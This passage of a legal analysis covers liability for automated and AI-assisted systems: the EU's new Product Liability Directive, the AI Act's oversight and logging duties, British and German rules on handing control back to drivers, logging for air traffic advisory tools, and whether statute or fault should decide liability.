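Legislation now resolves some of these questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date. Without the correction, neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December, because the old rules cover only products placed on the market before that day.

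Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and courts apply the national text. Systems already on the market stay under the old rules, so one control room may contain some products under the old rules and some under the new.

Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it is supplied alone or inside a machine. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. An organisation that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could include an air navigation service provider that writes its own tool. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can also become its manufacturer.

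A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, foreseeable use and the product's ability, if any, to keep learning after sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so. That matches the Spanish Supreme Court's reasoning about TCAS.

Under the old rules, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. That defence no longer works for software, updates or missing safety updates that remain within the maker's control. A maker who can update the route-change tool remotely but leaves a known fault in place can therefore be liable for as long as that control lasts. The maker isn't liable if legal requirements caused the defect. Something close to this protected the TCAS makers from liability over the reversal logic. The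 maker also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

The injured passenger still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. And the court presumes a defect if:

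- the maker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a passenger who shows that it is likely also benefits from a presumption. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

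The controller's lateness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the passenger, so the maker may have to pay for all the damage and then try to recover part of it from the controller's employer under national law. Under Arizona law, by contrast, Skyguide's failings halved what ACSS had to pay. An injured person's own fault can still reduce the claim, so a driver who was looking at a phone may receive less than a pedestrian hit by the same car.

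The maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. But a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract beforehand not to reclaim damages from that firm.

Only natural persons can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. An airline whose aircraft is damaged must rely on its contracts or on other law. Claimants have three years from when they could reasonably have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to claim generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

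### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties but does not provide for compensation. Article 14 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for overseers to respond.

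Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as some in employment and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the resulting package weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. A designer should plan for the later dates but build the logging now, because someone could bring a product liability claim sooner.

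For aircraft and cars, the Act works mainly through other legislation. EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write the technical rules for those sectors, such as those EASA is preparing. An air traffic tool may therefore never fall directly under Article 14.

The postponement also weakens product liability claims. A breach of a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect, but a claimant can't rely on a requirement that doesn't apply yet.

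### When a driver becomes responsible again

Two countries have laws on the handover. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars the government has authorised as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

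The immunity ends when the person takes control. If the car issues a takeover request, the immunity also ends when the transition period runs out, whether or not the person has responded. That period must be long enough for the person to get ready and take over. The car must drive safely and legally during the period, and must handle the situation safely if nobody responds.

Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, drivers may turn their attention from the traffic and the controls while an automated function is driving, but must stay alert enough to resume control. They must take over "without undue delay" when the system requests it, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The Act treats the person who switched on the function as the driver throughout.

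| Situation | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving, with no request | Immune | May look away, but must stay ready |
| Obvious trouble, but no request | Immune | Must take over |
| Request made, no response yet | Immune until the period ends | Must take over without undue delay |
| The person has taken control | Responsible | Responsible |

The difference matters most when the car misses a danger and doesn't alert the person in the driver's seat. In Britain, if the car fails to detect a motorcyclist and issues no request to take over, that person commits no driving offence by missing the danger too. In Germany, a court has to decide whether the danger was obvious to someone whom the law allowed to look away. The British rule is easier to apply and fits the evidence that people are bad at monitoring, but the German rule gives drivers a reason to react to trouble that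 the car has missed.

Each rule has a weakness in the first seconds after a request to take over. Suppose a British driver has ten seconds and grabs the wheel after three. The immunity ends then, even though the driver may not yet understand the traffic. A driver who waits keeps it for up to seven more seconds. Courts will presumably allow for this when they judge whether the driver was careful in those seconds, but the rule still gives drivers a reason to wait. The German phrase doesn't specify a number of seconds, so a court can take account of dense traffic and ordinary variation in takeover times, but no driver can know the limit in advance.

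In Britain and Germany, the victim of an accident involving a self-driving car can claim compensation without waiting to find out whether the driver was at fault. A 2018 British law makes the insurer pay when a self-driving car causes an accident, and the insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even without being at fault and must carry insurance. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. For accidents under automated driving, Germany doubled the upper limits on the keeper's strict liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property.

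The British immunity depends on further regulations and authorisations. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is relevant to the argument over the name "Autopilot".

### What to record

All of these rules depend on what happened within a few seconds. To apply the British rule, a court has to know when the request came, how long the period was and when the driver took control. Section 63a of the German Act requires the car to store the time and position at every change of control, every takeover request and every technical fault. These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the driver could see.

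A system that gives advice needs a fuller record:

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The exact advice, and the data behind it | Whether the advice was wrong, and whether the fault lay in the software or the data |
| When the computer produced it, and when and how the person received it | When the response delay began |
| The person's first input, the final action and any reason for rejecting the advice | Whether the response was late, weak, opposite or deliberate |
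| The mode before and after, and who or what changed it | Who had control |
| The software version and all adjustable settings | Whether a known fault was present, and who had chosen the settings |
| Other alerts and tasks at that moment | Whether the person had a real chance to respond |

The record should include what appeared on the screen, not just what the computer sent to it, although even that can't prove that the person noticed it.

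The records should share one clock, or the maker should regularly measure the difference between the clocks. If the tool's clock is two seconds behind the voice recorder's, a controller who answered in four seconds seems to have taken six. This hardly matters with a budget of 2.6 minutes, but it makes a prompt response look late when a pilot should start within five seconds. The records must also be fine enough to avoid the kind of dispute that the coarse altitude records caused after Überlingen.

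Six months is too short to keep the record of a serious event, since a claimant may have three years to sue and may learn of a defect late. German law extends its six-month limit to three years if a car was in an accident. An organisation can sensibly delete routine data early, as long as an accident, a near miss or a complaint automatically stops the deletion.

The contract should also settle who holds the system's logs. Under the new directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. If the passenger sues the maker but the controller's employer holds the logs, that order may produce nothing useful. The contract should therefore give the maker a right to a copy. It should give the controller the same right, because the logs may be the only evidence that the advice came late.

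Detailed logs can make people fear that every small error will be used against them. Controllers who expect that may report fewer mistakes. One answer is to give only safety staff routine access and to release data on individuals only after a serious event, under rules that staff helped to write.

### Statute or fault

The strongest reason to fix liability by statute is that the victim gets paid without having to find out who was careless. Companies also know the rule in advance and can insure themselves accordingly. Some accidents will happen even if everybody takes care, and Simoncini and Contissa (2013) argue that liability rules can move the risk of these accidents to the parties best able to spread it. Unlike a controller, an insurer or manufacturer can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

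An advantage of fault-based liability is that a court decides after the facts are known, so it can distinguish a controller who was reading a magazine from one who had two other conflicts to solve. A statute has to draw its line beforehand, perhaps before anyone knows how the system tends to fail. A person with immunity also has less reason to stay alert. Contissa also reports the objection that strict liability burdens software producers so heavily that useful programs may never appear. This is a real drawback, but without strict liability the victims bear more of the cost of accidents.

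Statute is better for deciding who pays the victim first and when responsibility passes between machine and person, because both must be known in advance. Fault is better for dividing the cost among companies afterwards and for deciding whether anyone deserves punishment. Britain's rules for self-driving cars come close to this division. In air traffic management, where the parties are few and insured and their actions are well recorded, contracts can settle more of these questions.

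The EU has only partly settled liability in advance. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc reports that when the European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

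Kokalari's reply is incomplete, because the AI Act doesn't provide for compensation. The new Product Liability Directive does, and it covers much of what the Socialists and Greens want for people harmed by defective AI. It doesn't help when the software was sound and the organisation using it was careless, for instance by leaving one controller to answer too many alerts. It may not cover harm during testing either, since a maker isn't liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. The European courts have yet to decide whether a test car like the one in Tempe counts as "put into service".
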